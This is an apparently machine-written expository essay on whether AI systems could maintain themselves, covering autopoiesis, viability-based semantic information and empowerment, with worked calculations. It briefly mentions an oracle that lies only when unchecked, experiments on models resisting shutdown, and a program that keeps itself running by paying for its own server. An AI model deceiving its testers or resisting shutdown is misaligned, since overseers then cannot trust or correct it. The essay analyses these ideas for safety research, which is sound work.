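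For safety, the most worrying case is when two goals produce the same behaviour during testing but different behaviour afterwards. For example, an oracle that lies only when nobody can check gives the same checkable answers as an honest one. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1 on each of those answers, so more tests of the same kind would not change the odds that the oracle is honest.

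## What counts as self-maintenance, and could a machine have it?

The language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes went to the goal square because it was prompted to, but a bacterium stays alive without being instructed. A tradition in theoretical biology explains this difference by how the bacterium's parts depend on one another. The parts keep breaking down, and the bacterium survives only because its own activity keeps replacing them. No AI system in general use does this. Some biologists think no computer program could, while at least one philosopher thinks a fairly simple robot could. They disagree partly about what machines can do and partly about what counts as self-maintenance.

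### How a cell keeps itself going

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, and these components keep the network running and set it apart from its surroundings as a single unit.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how this works in a free-living cell:

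1. Metabolism turns nutrients into fats, proteins and other large molecules.
2. The fats assemble into a membrane, and the proteins fold into their working shapes. This depends on the fluid inside the cell having the right composition.
3. Proteins in the membrane let nutrients in and waste out, which supplies metabolism and keeps the fluid as it should be.

A cell's membrane keeps the chemicals that metabolism needs from drifting away, and the membrane depends on metabolism for repair. Biologists call this mutual dependence organisational closure, although the cell still has to take in energy and matter from outside. A car factory lacks this closure because it produces cars, while other companies produce its walls and machines.

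A cell is also precarious. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024), following Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson, defines a precarious system as a network in which each process would stop or run down without the support of the others. Such a system therefore has to keep "buying time" against the decay of its own parts.

### Three conditions for an autonomous agent

Autopoiesis explains how a system can keep itself in existence, but not when its behaviour counts as action. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions for action. A system that meets all three is often called an autonomous agent, a much narrower term than "agent" in AI safety.

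- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. An observer can group a desk, a pen and a lamp together as a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them a unit.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird supplies very little. It only has to change the terms of the interaction, as the bird does by tilting its wings.
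- **Normativity:** the system regulates what it does by a norm that it generates itself, so it can fail. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find enough sugar.

Barandiaran and colleagues use examples to show why all three are necessary. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body but don't serve any norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's needs, but the cat is the one acting.

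The norms don't require a mind. If a bacterium's network of reactions stops without sugar, sugar is good for the bacterium whatever any observer thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require metabolism either. They treat life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, and would accept other networks of processes that sustain one another, such as habits.

The philosopher Alvaro Moreno separates self-maintenance from action more explicitly. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) explains that Moreno calls a system autonomous if it actively maintains its identity, for instance by adjusting its internal organisation. To be an agent, the system must also change its surroundings for its own benefit. A cell that only rebalanced its internal chemistry would be autonomous but not an agent.

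### A flame, a hurricane, a virus and a bacterium

A candle flame seems to satisfy the part of Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition that requires a network of interdependent processes. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into vapour, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. Each process would stop without the others.

A candle flame doesn't count as self-maintaining because it doesn't regulate anything. In a draught, the flame bends as the air pushes it, and nothing in it works to keep it alight. Jaeger adds that organisms use energy to build the structures that channel their energy, such as enzymes and membranes. A flame depends on a wick that a candle maker put there.

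A hurricane also feeds itself, but it can't turn back towards warm water when the winds carry it over land. Tomczyk cites the biologist Howard Pattee's criterion that an autonomous system must be able to select between alternatives, which rules out both flames and hurricanes. Both maintain themselves, so self-maintenance alone doesn't make something an agent.

A virus fails for a different reason. The host cell copies it, although the virus can look as though it is trying to copy itself. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that a virus lacks the organisation to produce such behaviour by itself, and that cells are the simplest agents. A bacterium passes every test. It makes its own membrane, powers its own swimming, and swims in ways that help its metabolism continue. It also meets Moreno's requirement, since it changes its surroundings whenever it takes in food.

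### Lasting, being maintained and maintaining oneself

Some things last only because nothing disturbs them. A language model's weights, saved in a file on a disk in a drawer, will be the same next year if the disk survives. The file does nothing to preserve itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, called this "mere inertial persistence" and contrasted it with the persistence of an organism, which has to keep doing something to last.

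A popular chatbot lasts because people maintain it. Its developer pays for the electricity, replaces broken chips and fixes the software. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and find that it fails individuality and normativity and partly fails asymmetry. The hardware is unaffected by what the model computes, or by whether it computes anything. The model also isn't precarious, because it doesn't decay when it fails to act.

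The chatbot's answers attract the customers whose fees pay for its upkeep, but a toll bridge also earns the money for its own repairs. The bacterium itself responds when it runs short of food, whereas if the chatbot's income falls, the company's staff have to notice and respond while the model goes on answering questions as before.

Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that ChatGPT often failed to notice its mistakes unless a user asked about them. This is weaker evidence now, because coding agents routinely run the programs they write, see them fail and try again. But the user still sets the standard, and failing to meet it doesn't damage the agent.

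It could become harder to tell whether a machine is being maintained or maintaining itself. A program might earn fees, rent its own server and switch to a cheaper one when its balance runs low. People would still run the server, much as farmers grow other people's food, but the program would be responding to a threat to its own existence. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an attempt to give a software agent on a public blockchain an identity of its own. It is more cautious about normativity, which it approaches only as an economic precondition.

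### Jaeger's case against machine agents

Jaeger argues that an algorithm is always a tool. People provide its instructions, its data, the computer it runs on and, ultimately, its goals. A language model may choose its own intermediate steps, but people trained it to complete text. An organism's main goal is to stay alive, and this goal comes from its own organisation.

The trouble with this argument is that a goal can come from outside and still become the system's own. Suppose chemists designed a living cell and assembled it from bottled ingredients. People would have decided everything about it, but it would then have to maintain itself like any other cell. Jaeger presumably has to allow for this, since he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. Whether a goal is the system's own then depends on how the system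 works now, not on who designed it.

Soto and Sonnenschein, who credit Ali Hossaini with raising the question of whether machines could have true agency, face the same difficulty. They emphasise that organisms come only from earlier organisms, whereas flames appear whenever the conditions are right. Every organism so far has come from another, but it doesn't follow that an assembled cell would be less able to keep itself alive.

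Jaeger's argument about hardware and software is better. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines, and deleting the program leaves the machine intact. In a cell, the DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, but these enzymes work only if they fold correctly, which depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains and the DNA does not specify. Nobody can extract the cell's "program" and run it elsewhere. A chatbot isn't precarious because its program is separate from its hardware, and its outputs normally don't affect whether that hardware survives.

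Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis. Researchers have long known how to make self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change according to simple rules. He also cites mathematical arguments that any such simulation of an organism must be incomplete. A simpler objection to counting these programs as self-maintaining is that the pattern renews itself only inside the simulation. A simulated membrane doesn't protect the computer it runs on, and people keep that computer powered.

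### Schwitzgebel's robot

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel avoids this objection by including the hardware. He imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it runs out of power. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. It has three processors, so two can keep it running while it replaces the third. It also checks its plastic shell for cracks, for example by sensing light that leaks in.

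Schwitzgebel considers this robot minimally autopoietic and sees no obstacle in principle to building it with standard tools. The usual objections don't trouble him much:

- The robot relies on deliveries, but people also rely on vitamins that their bodies can't make.
- It replaces parts only occasionally, but one could put it in acid, so that it had to keep renewing a protective coating.
- It doesn't reproduce, but autopoiesis is not usually thought to require reproduction.

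He also quotes Maturana and Varela's remark that a system's organisation does not determine what its components are made of.

The comparison with vitamins is the weak point, because a person builds proteins and cells out of small molecules, while the robot takes in finished processors that only an enormous industry can make. Schwitzgebel suggests that the robot could assemble a leg from three delivered pieces, but that is still far from making the pieces. The robot resembles a virus in relying on machinery outside itself, although, unlike a virus, it acts to get what it needs.

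If the system were defined to include the factories, it would produce its own parts, but it would also contain thousands of people, so it would hardly be a machine maintaining itself. The robot is better described as partly self-maintaining, because it finds its own energy and organises its own repairs but depends on others to make its parts.

Schwitzgebel goes further and says one could argue that his desktop computer is autopoietic, since it monitors itself for errors, repels viruses, and indirectly gets replacement parts by acting on him. If this is enough, so many ordinary devices are autopoietic that we learn little about how a system survives by calling it autopoietic.

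### Accounts that don't require metabolism

Tomczyk notes that Varela introduced autonomy as a generalisation of autopoiesis that could apply outside biology. She expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone builds one, would function just like a living organism without being biologically alive.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) is about machine consciousness, but some of its indicators concern self-maintenance. To meet them, a system would have to work to stay in existence, and it would have to keep its energy supply, temperature and hardware within safe limits as part of its own processing. Chandaria and colleagues say that current AI systems completely lack the first property because external infrastructure guarantees their existence. They add that "radically self-sufficient robots" might change this.

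Chandaria and colleagues also want self-maintenance to be part of the system's organisation "rather than a programmed goal". This is hard to apply to Schwitzgebel's robot, because someone programmed it to look for light, but it will fall apart if it doesn't find any.

### The system's own dynamics and the observer's description

In *Agency at the Interface* (December 2025), Horibe and Suzuki try to separate what a system does from what an observer reads into it. They require a loop inside the system. A bacterium, for example, compresses molecular detail into a few chemical signals that control how its flagella, the filaments it swims with, rotate. An observer builds a separate model that describes the bacterium as if it were, say, trying to reach as much sugar as possible.

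When conditions change, a bacterium may have to stop seeking sugar to protect its metabolism. Sugar normally attracts bacteria, but they swim away from it at concentrations high enough to upset their water balance or acidity. An observer could predict this reversal by assuming that the bacteria were protecting their metabolism, but not by assuming that they were maximising sugar.

Horibe and Suzuki don't count a rolling stone as an agent, nor the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. They grant that language models have the required loop, since these models compress their input into internal variables that steer later output. But they don't count language models as agents either, because developers shaped those variables to fit an external objective.

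This repeats Jaeger's argument about where goals come from and has the same weakness. One of Horibe and Suzuki's main examples of a system reorganising itself is the bacterium *E. coli*, which shuts down genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means oxygen is about to run out. When experimenters reversed this relationship, the bacteria lost much of the response. But this happened through selection on the population over generations, and no single bacterium adapted to the new relationship. Retraining a language model also changes it by selection from outside.

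Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that their proposed measurements are made from an observer's point of view. An agent's dynamics are supposed to go beyond any fixed model an observer might use, but an experiment can only rule out the models that somebody has tried.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments could settle how far a system maintains itself. One could stop its activity and see whether it lasts less long, then restore the activity and withdraw outside help. (Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure uses a related comparison, but disrupts only the system's information about its environment.) The likely results differ for each of the main examples:

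| System | If its own activity stopped | If outside upkeep stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model file on a disk in a drawer | No change, since it has none | It would last until the disk failed |
| Popular chatbot | Customers would leave, and the company might withdraw it | It would stop when the power went off |
| Schwitzgebel's robot | It would lose power and fall apart | It would last until it needed a part it couldn't get |
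| Bacterium in a pond | It would die | No change, since nobody looks after it |

Another test is to change what the system needs. Suppose experimenters rewired the robot so that bright light drained its battery. A robot that kept heading for the light would be following a fixed rule that had happened to keep it running. If it learned to stay in the shade, this would be good evidence that it was regulating its behaviour according to what it needed to survive, as the bacteria do when they avoid too much sugar.

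If a robot passed all these tests and also made its own parts from raw materials, Jaeger could still refuse to call it an agent because people had designed it. No further experiment would settle the disagreement, which would be about what "agent" means. The choice of word would also make little difference to how dangerous the robot was. Soto and Sonnenschein doubt that machines can be agents, but they still want governments to regulate AI because of the harm it could do.

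A system can also resist being switched off without maintaining itself. Some experiments test whether language models resist shutdown, but a model that blocked its own shutdown would still depend on people for electricity.

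## How can self-maintenance be measured?

A bacterium that is stopped from swimming dies sooner, but this doesn't show how swimming helped it survive. A bacterium that swam just as hard in random directions would often starve too, so the benefit depends partly on where it swims. In 2018, Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a way to measure this part of the benefit by calculating how much worse a system would do at staying in existence if its internal state no longer matched its surroundings.

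The method works well on small models whose rules are fully known. It is less useful for deciding whether an AI system maintains itself, because it measures how much information helps a system last, even if someone else maintains it, and the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

### Scrambling what a system knows

The calculation has six steps:

1. Draw a boundary between the system *X* and its environment *Y*.
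2. Choose a timescale *τ*, such as a year for a bird.
3. Give a probability to every combination of system state and environment state at the start.
4. Choose a viability function, which gives a number for how far the system still exists.
5. Work out what happens up to time *τ* and calculate the viability.
6. Go back to the start, pair systems with environments at random, and repeat step 5.

Random pairing keeps the same systems and the same environments but destroys any match between them. The difference in viability between the two runs is the viability value of information:

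*ΔV = V(unscrambled) − V(scrambled)*

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a system's viability at time *τ* as its negative entropy, *V = −H(X)*. Dead matter can take far more arrangements than living matter, so a bird that is more likely to be dead after a year has higher entropy and lower viability.

If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year, so the information has almost no value for a rock. If someone moves hurricanes around the Caribbean in summer, there is still warm water below them and cool air above, and an hour later they are about as strong as they would have been. But if someone moves a bird that remembers where it hid food to a different forest, the bird probably won't find the food and is more likely to die.

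A hurricane therefore scores about as low as a rock, even though, unlike a rock, it helps to keep itself going. The method is useful for separating the bird from the hurricane, but a low score doesn't show that a system fails to maintain itself.

### Which bits matter

Suppose a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and another 1,000 bits about its environment that it never uses. Scrambling all of this information lowers the system's viability, but doesn't show which bit was responsible.

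Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambles. Each of these sorts the possible states of the environment into groups, and the system can no longer tell apart the states within a group. Some partial scrambles leave viability unchanged. The one among them that preserves the least information gives the amount of semantic information:

*S = smallest I(X;Y) that leaves V unchanged*

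Here *I(X;Y)* is the mutual information at the start. Dividing by the original amount gives the semantic efficiency, the share of a system's information that matters to its survival:

*η = S / I(X;Y)*

For the system with 1,001 bits, *S* is 1 bit and *η* is about 0.1%. The bird can lose some information too. In an example from a University of Rochester article, moving a bird 100 feet within its forest cuts some of its connections with its surroundings but leaves enough for it to survive.

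### An agent looking for food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert demonstrate the method on a simulated agent in a row of five places. The agent starts at place 3, and the food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent knows where the food is and moves towards it one place at a time. It can eat once the food is at most one place away, and it dies if it doesn't eat for five steps. Since it can tell five equally likely cases apart, it starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information.

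Some of this is useless. Food at places 2, 3 and 4 is already within reach, so the agent gains nothing by knowing which of the three it is. If the food is at place 1 or 5, the agent has to know which way to go. This leaves three groups with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the information needed to tell them apart is

*S = 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.464 + 0.442 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits*

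The efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6. Merging the groups any further would cause more deaths. For example, an agent that couldn't tell place 1 from place 3 would sometimes wait in the middle while the food was at place 1.

The value of the information is about 22.1 bits. This number is much larger because it measures the change in viability, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave the "dead" state an entropy of 100 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After a full scramble, the agent's target is unrelated to the food's location. The food is at one of the ends with probability 2/5, and in that case three of the five possible targets leave it out of reach. So the agent starves in 2/5 × 3/5 = 24% of cases, and 24% of 100 bits is 24 bits. The full calculation, which also includes details such as food that spoils, gives 22.1.

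Giving death an entropy of 200 bits would have roughly doubled the value without changing the 1.37 bits. The values for two systems can therefore be compared only if the analyst has measured their "dead" states on the same scale.

In a second version, the agent runs away from where it believes the food is. If the food is at place 1, it runs to place 5 and starves. After a scramble, it is sometimes wrong about where the food is and runs into it by accident. Knowledge makes this agent worse off, so the value of that knowledge is negative, about −13.7 bits. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because *S* counts the bits that affect survival, whether they help or hurt it. Reporting only *S* would give both agents the same score, even though the second is very bad at staying alive.

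Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare the value of information with the least energy needed to acquire it. In the first version, each of the 2.32 bits is worth about 9.5 times this minimum. The ratio can be far higher for information about real food. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and there is time to visit only one, knowing where it is yields half a million more joules on average than guessing. At room temperature, acquiring that one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

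### What a system remembers and what it observes

The agent in this example has all its information at the start, like the bird that remembers where it hid its food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this stored semantic information. A bacterium has to keep checking its surroundings as it swims, and they call the information it gathers observed semantic information.

To measure observed information, they use transfer entropy:

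*T = I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)*

Transfer entropy is the number of bits by which the environment's current state improves a prediction of the system's next state when the system's current state is already known. Its sum over all steps is the total flow of information into the system. The analyst then scrambles this flow while leaving the starting conditions unchanged. Suppose food is equally likely to be at A or B, and an agent that doesn't know which looks before it moves. The agent gains 1 bit by looking. If the analyst scrambles what it sees, the agent goes to the right place only half the time.

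In an AI agent, the language model's weights would hold the stored information, and the scaffold would supply the observed information.

Information that the environment has about a system can also help the system survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin automatically. If the person is the system and the device is part of the environment, the person depends on what the environment observes. A chatbot similarly depends on what its owner observes.

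### How accurately does a forager have to aim?

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a forager somewhat more realistic than the very simple five-place agent. It moves around a square field on a limited tank of fuel and refuels by collecting food. It detects food up to 4 units away, heads straight for it, and collects any food within 1 unit.

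The researchers defined viability as the forager's expected lifetime. They scrambled its information by adding noise to its sensor, so that the forager set off in a random direction within some range on either side of the correct one. The sensor provides no information if this range covers the whole circle, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if it covers an eighth of the circle. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

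A little noise hardly mattered. Beyond a certain point, which Sowinski and colleagues call the semantic threshold, lifetimes fell sharply. If *r* is the distance at which the forager collects food and *R* is the distance at which it detects food, the threshold is

*log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))*

With *r* = 1 and *R* = 4, this is about 3.6 bits, because a forager heading for food 4 units away will pass within 1 unit of it as long as its direction is off by no more than 14.5°. That allows a range of 29°, or about 8% of the circle. More accuracy would only shorten its trip slightly, while less would make it miss some of its food.

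The threshold does not depend on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel. It was also the same for four search strategies, but this is a fairly weak test because the strategies differ only in how the forager wanders when it isn't heading for food.

With an accurate sensor, the simulations averaged about 750 steps, or 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. A forager with a useless sensor, starting with half a tank, can expect to last

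*0.5 / (1 − v/v\*)*

tankfuls, where *v* is its speed and *v\** is the speed at which it would bump into enough food by accident. At the main speed in the simulations, *v* = 20 and *v\** = 50, which gives about 0.83 tankfuls. As *v* approaches *v\**, even a blind forager becomes practically immortal, and information is then worth almost nothing to it. A system that someone else keeps well supplied is in the same position.

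### Who decides what counts as alive?

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from the system itself, unlike a goal that an outsider assigns. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously emphasise that the scientist chooses the viability function. This second description seems more accurate. The model's rules determine when a forager runs out of fuel, but the researchers decided that running out counts as death.

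Measuring negative entropy doesn't require listing which states count as alive, which would be extremely hard even for a single bacterium. It also puts an upper limit on the probability that a system is in one of those states. Suppose a machine has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2²⁰ are working ones. If its entropy is 60 bits, the probability that it works is at most about (100 − 60)/(100 − 20), or one half. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system works, since a machine that has seized up in one known position has zero entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure would barely change if one turned into the other.

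An analyst who can list the working states can instead define viability as the probability of being in one of them. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) takes this approach and notes that the result depends on the time chosen for the calculation. For example, the five-place agent can't have starved after one step, whatever it knows. After 20 steps it is almost certainly dead, because there was only one piece of food. The information therefore has almost no value at either time, but it has a lot after five steps.

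The score also depends on the starting probabilities. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's hurricanes score low because they only move between places with warm water. If an analyst also included stretches of cold sea, which have no hurricanes, random pairing would put some of the storms over cold water, where they would die within days. The hurricanes would then score higher without behaving any differently.

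The analyst's role can be reduced by deriving the boundary between survival and destruction from the system's own processes. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul did this in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* for a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. They mapped the 352 processes that make up the glider and how each depends on the others, then used this map to derive which surroundings the glider can survive. It lasts to the next step in only about one in 790 of all the arrangements with a glider at the centre.

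Once someone has chosen the glider to study, nothing about this boundary is arbitrary. But deriving it requires knowing every rule of the glider's world, and nobody knows a real organism or a data centre in such detail. Beer (2025) finds that nearly all models of cells include limits beyond which the cell dies, but that modellers have almost no systematic way of setting them.

A simpler approach is to measure how likely a system is to persist and look for signs that predict it. In *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators*, Egbert and Pérez-Mercader (2018) introduce ways to measure the viability of structures sustained by a flow of energy. They then use information theory to judge how well a measurable quantity, or indicator, tracks viability. For a program that pays for its own server, the obvious indicator would be its bank balance. An observer could use the balance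 to predict whether the program will keep running, but a good indicator need not be something the program itself monitors.

### Searching for agents

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that analysts could make the choice of boundary, timescale and starting conditions less subjective by trying many and keeping the ones that give the highest score. They could then look for agents without deciding beforehand where they are. On this proposal, the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent.

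One difficulty is that the viability values of separate systems add up. Suppose two birds live far apart and each remembers where it stored its own food. If an analyst draws one boundary around both, the value of the information is twice as high as for either bird. A search for the highest total would therefore select the pair, even though the birds don't interact. Dividing the value by the number of bits doesn't help, because the pair then scores the same as a single bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures would be best for such a search.

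A search might also find some very simple agents. In *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023) describe spots in a simulated chemical reaction that feed on an unevenly spread substance. A spot grows faster on the side with more food and shrinks on the other, so it moves towards the food. Some real oil droplets similarly move towards more alkaline water, where the reaction that drives them runs faster. If an analyst scrambled the effect of the surroundings on their direction, the spots and droplets would probably not last as long, so they should have some observed semantic information. Neither is alive, which fits Kolchinsky and Wolpert's view that a lot of semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

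### Six metrics in place of one

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose measuring several properties and reporting them as a profile instead of combining them into a single score for agency.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Semantic closure index | How much of the machinery that turns signals into effects the system makes or maintains itself |
| Measurement–control complementarity | How well sensing predicts later actions, and actions predict later sensing |
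| Anticipatory modulation index | How much the system's internal variables add to a prediction of its actions, beyond its history and current inputs |
| Affordance reconstruction rate | How often the system gains new ways of sensing and acting that keep it viable |
| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether the system keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed description could generate |
| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | How much skill the system gains for its costs while staying viable |

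The semantic closure index is the most relevant to self-maintenance. The analyst gives each necessary part a weight for how much it matters to viability, then calculates

*SCI = weight of the working parts the system maintains itself / weight of all the parts*

Suppose a program that pays for its own server depends on its code, the network and the hardware, with invented weights of 2, 3 and 5. If it can repair only its code, its index is 2/10, or 0.2. A bacterium makes its own receptors and the proteins that respond to them, so it should score much higher. The program might still make excellent use of information to stay online, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure would detect. The two measures capture different properties, and a profile can report both.

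López-Díaz and Gershenson expect that an ordinary machine may score high on skill but low on closure, while a cell may score high on closure but lower on gaining new ways to sense and act. They call the programme preliminary, and each metric requires further choices, such as the weights in the closure index or how far ahead to predict. They recommend testing some of these choices, for example by interrupting a part to see whether the system restores it, and by repeating the analysis with different boundaries and timescales. A result that holds under such changes would be much more convincing than any single number.

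### A model file, a chatbot and a program that pays its way

An invented example, with made-up probabilities, shows how Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method might apply to AI. Viability here is the probability that a system still works at the end of the period, which is easier to apply to software than negative entropy.

| System and period | What the analyst scrambles | Still works, unscrambled | Still works, scrambled | Value of information |
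|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file in a drawer, one year | What its weights encode about the world | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Chatbot run by a company, one day | Which question it is answering | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0 |
| Chatbot run by a company, one year | Which question it is answering | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| Program that pays for its own server, three months | Which server is cheap | 100% | 12.5% | 87.5 points |
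| The same program, with an owner who covers any shortfall | Which server is cheap | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The file's weights contain a lot of information about the world, but the disk would last just as long if they described an imaginary world, so the file's semantic information is zero. If the owner tests the file every month and deletes it when its answers are bad, an accurate file might have a 95% chance of surviving the year and a scrambled one a 5% chance. The value of the information would then be 90 percentage points, although the file does nothing to preserve itself with or without the tests.

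The method compares what happens with and without the information, but it doesn't test whether the system itself uses that information. This is a serious problem for detecting self-maintenance, which is supposed to come from the system's own activity.

The same problem arises with the chatbot. If it gave each user a reply meant for someone else, it would still be online the next day, but within a year the customers would leave and the company would shut it down. The measured value is therefore zero over a day and very high over a year, even though the chatbot never does anything to keep itself running.

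An analyst can test what maintains a chatbot by scrambling one kind of information at a time. Scrambling only the chatbot's information about threats to itself, such as falling income or a failing power supply, would not change its chances of continuing to run, because it receives no such information and does nothing about these threats. But if the analyst scrambled the company's information about the chatbot, such as server alarms, the service would soon fail. As with the artificial pancreas, the information that matters here flows from the system to its environment. This is good evidence that the company maintains the chatbot.

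The program that pays its own way would give the opposite result. Suppose that each month it can afford only one of two servers, and that each is equally likely to be the affordable one. The program reads the prices and always chooses correctly. If the analyst scrambles the prices it reads, it chooses correctly half the time, so its probability of surviving three months is ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%. Suppose it also takes in 10 bits of news each month that it doesn't use. Over three months it takes in 33 bits, of which only the 3 bits about prices matter, so its semantic efficiency is about 9%.

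But if an owner covers any shortfall, the value of this information drops to zero, even though the program reads the same prices and makes the same choices. The program is then like the blind forager in a field full of food. So a program that scores zero might still be able to keep itself running if its owner stopped paying.

The analyst also has to decide what would count as the chatbot's survival. If a company replaces the model behind a chatbot every few months, the service may have a 90% chance of lasting the year while the original weights have almost no chance of still being in use. Information about users' questions could greatly help the service survive while doing almost nothing to keep those weights in use. The result also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the system, since a system that includes the company's staff would respond to falling income.

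### Has anyone measured a real AI system?

No published work appears to apply Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure to a deployed AI system. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reviews where researchers have used the measure or could use it, and discusses simulated foragers, chemical reactors, synthetic cells and small non-living particles that process information. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) uses viability to value an agent's computations, but the work is theoretical and does not test an AI system.

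The work on synthetic cells comes closest to applying the measure to software, because these cells aren't alive either. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* suggests replacing survival with the completion of a set task, such as detecting a chemical signal and releasing a toxin that kills cancer cells. The same change would make a chatbot easy to score, but the score would then measure how useful information is for a goal that people chose, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert were trying to avoid. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) also generalises their approach so that survival no longer has the main role.

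The original method also requires a lot of computation, because it needs probabilities for every combination of system and environment states. Sowinski and colleagues had to ignore most of these combinations to make even their forager manageable, and one set of simulations still took about 8,000 hours of processor time. The full calculation is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters.

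In a simpler comparison, researchers could give an AI agent a budget in a simulated market for computing, run it many times with accurate prices and many times with shuffled ones, and count how often it stayed online in each case. The difference would estimate how much accurate prices help the agent stay online, without requiring a complete model of the agent. The researchers would have to let the agent run out of money, because an agent that they always rescued would stay online with either set of prices and score zero regardless of its abilities.

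## How can a system's reach be measured, and where does the system end?

An AI agent that its owner always rescues would score zero in that experiment, but it might still be able to delete files, spend money or log in to other computers. Researchers measure this reach by how many different outcomes a system's actions can reliably bring about. The result depends heavily on what counts as the system, because a language model has little reach by itself but may have a lot inside a scaffold.

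### What an agent could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent puts information into the world by acting and gets some of it back through its sensors. Its empowerment is the most information it could send itself in this way:

*E = max I(A;S)*

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the sensor reading after the last action, and *I(A;S)* is their mutual information. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

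Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, east, south or west, and senses which square it is in. In the open, the four moves have four distinct and certain results, so its empowerment for one move is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, the wall blocks both north and west, and either move leaves the robot where it is. Only three different results remain, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. (A wall on just one side costs it nothing, because staying put is then a fourth distinct result.)

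Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. The mouse on the icy floor ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time, so its choice between left and right gives it 0.19 bits of empowerment. If the ice always carried it to the opposite side, it would have a full bit, because it could reach either side by choosing the other.

Over several steps, many sequences of actions lead to the same place. If the robot can also stand still, it has 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions, but in the open they lead to only 61 squares, or 5.93 bits. From a corner they lead to 21 squares, or 4.39 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, describe the same kind of calculation for a maze. The computation grows quickly because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026)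 points out. For ten steps, the robot has almost ten million sequences.

Empowerment measures what a system could do, regardless of what it actually does. A robot that could patrol the grid but never moves has the same empowerment as one that does patrol it. An honest AI agent with an administrator's password has as much empowerment as a malicious one with the same password and skills. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a person working alongside a robot, and stresses that the behaviour that gives the maximum is used only to score the situation, not to predict what the person will do.

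### Effects the agent never sees

When Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's empowerment, they count only the effects that the agent can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, even indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron fire. This restriction makes sense for studying how sensors and limbs evolve together, which was one of their aims, but it is a drawback for AI safety. The forecaster from earlier, which can announce a 5% or a 99% chance that a bank will fail, has an empowerment of about 0.82 bits if it later reads whether the bank failed. If it never gets any news, its empowerment is zero, although its announcement does the bank just as much harm.

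The number of bits also doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. A program that can set any of 1,024 desktop backgrounds has 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only switch a hospital's power on or off has 1 bit.

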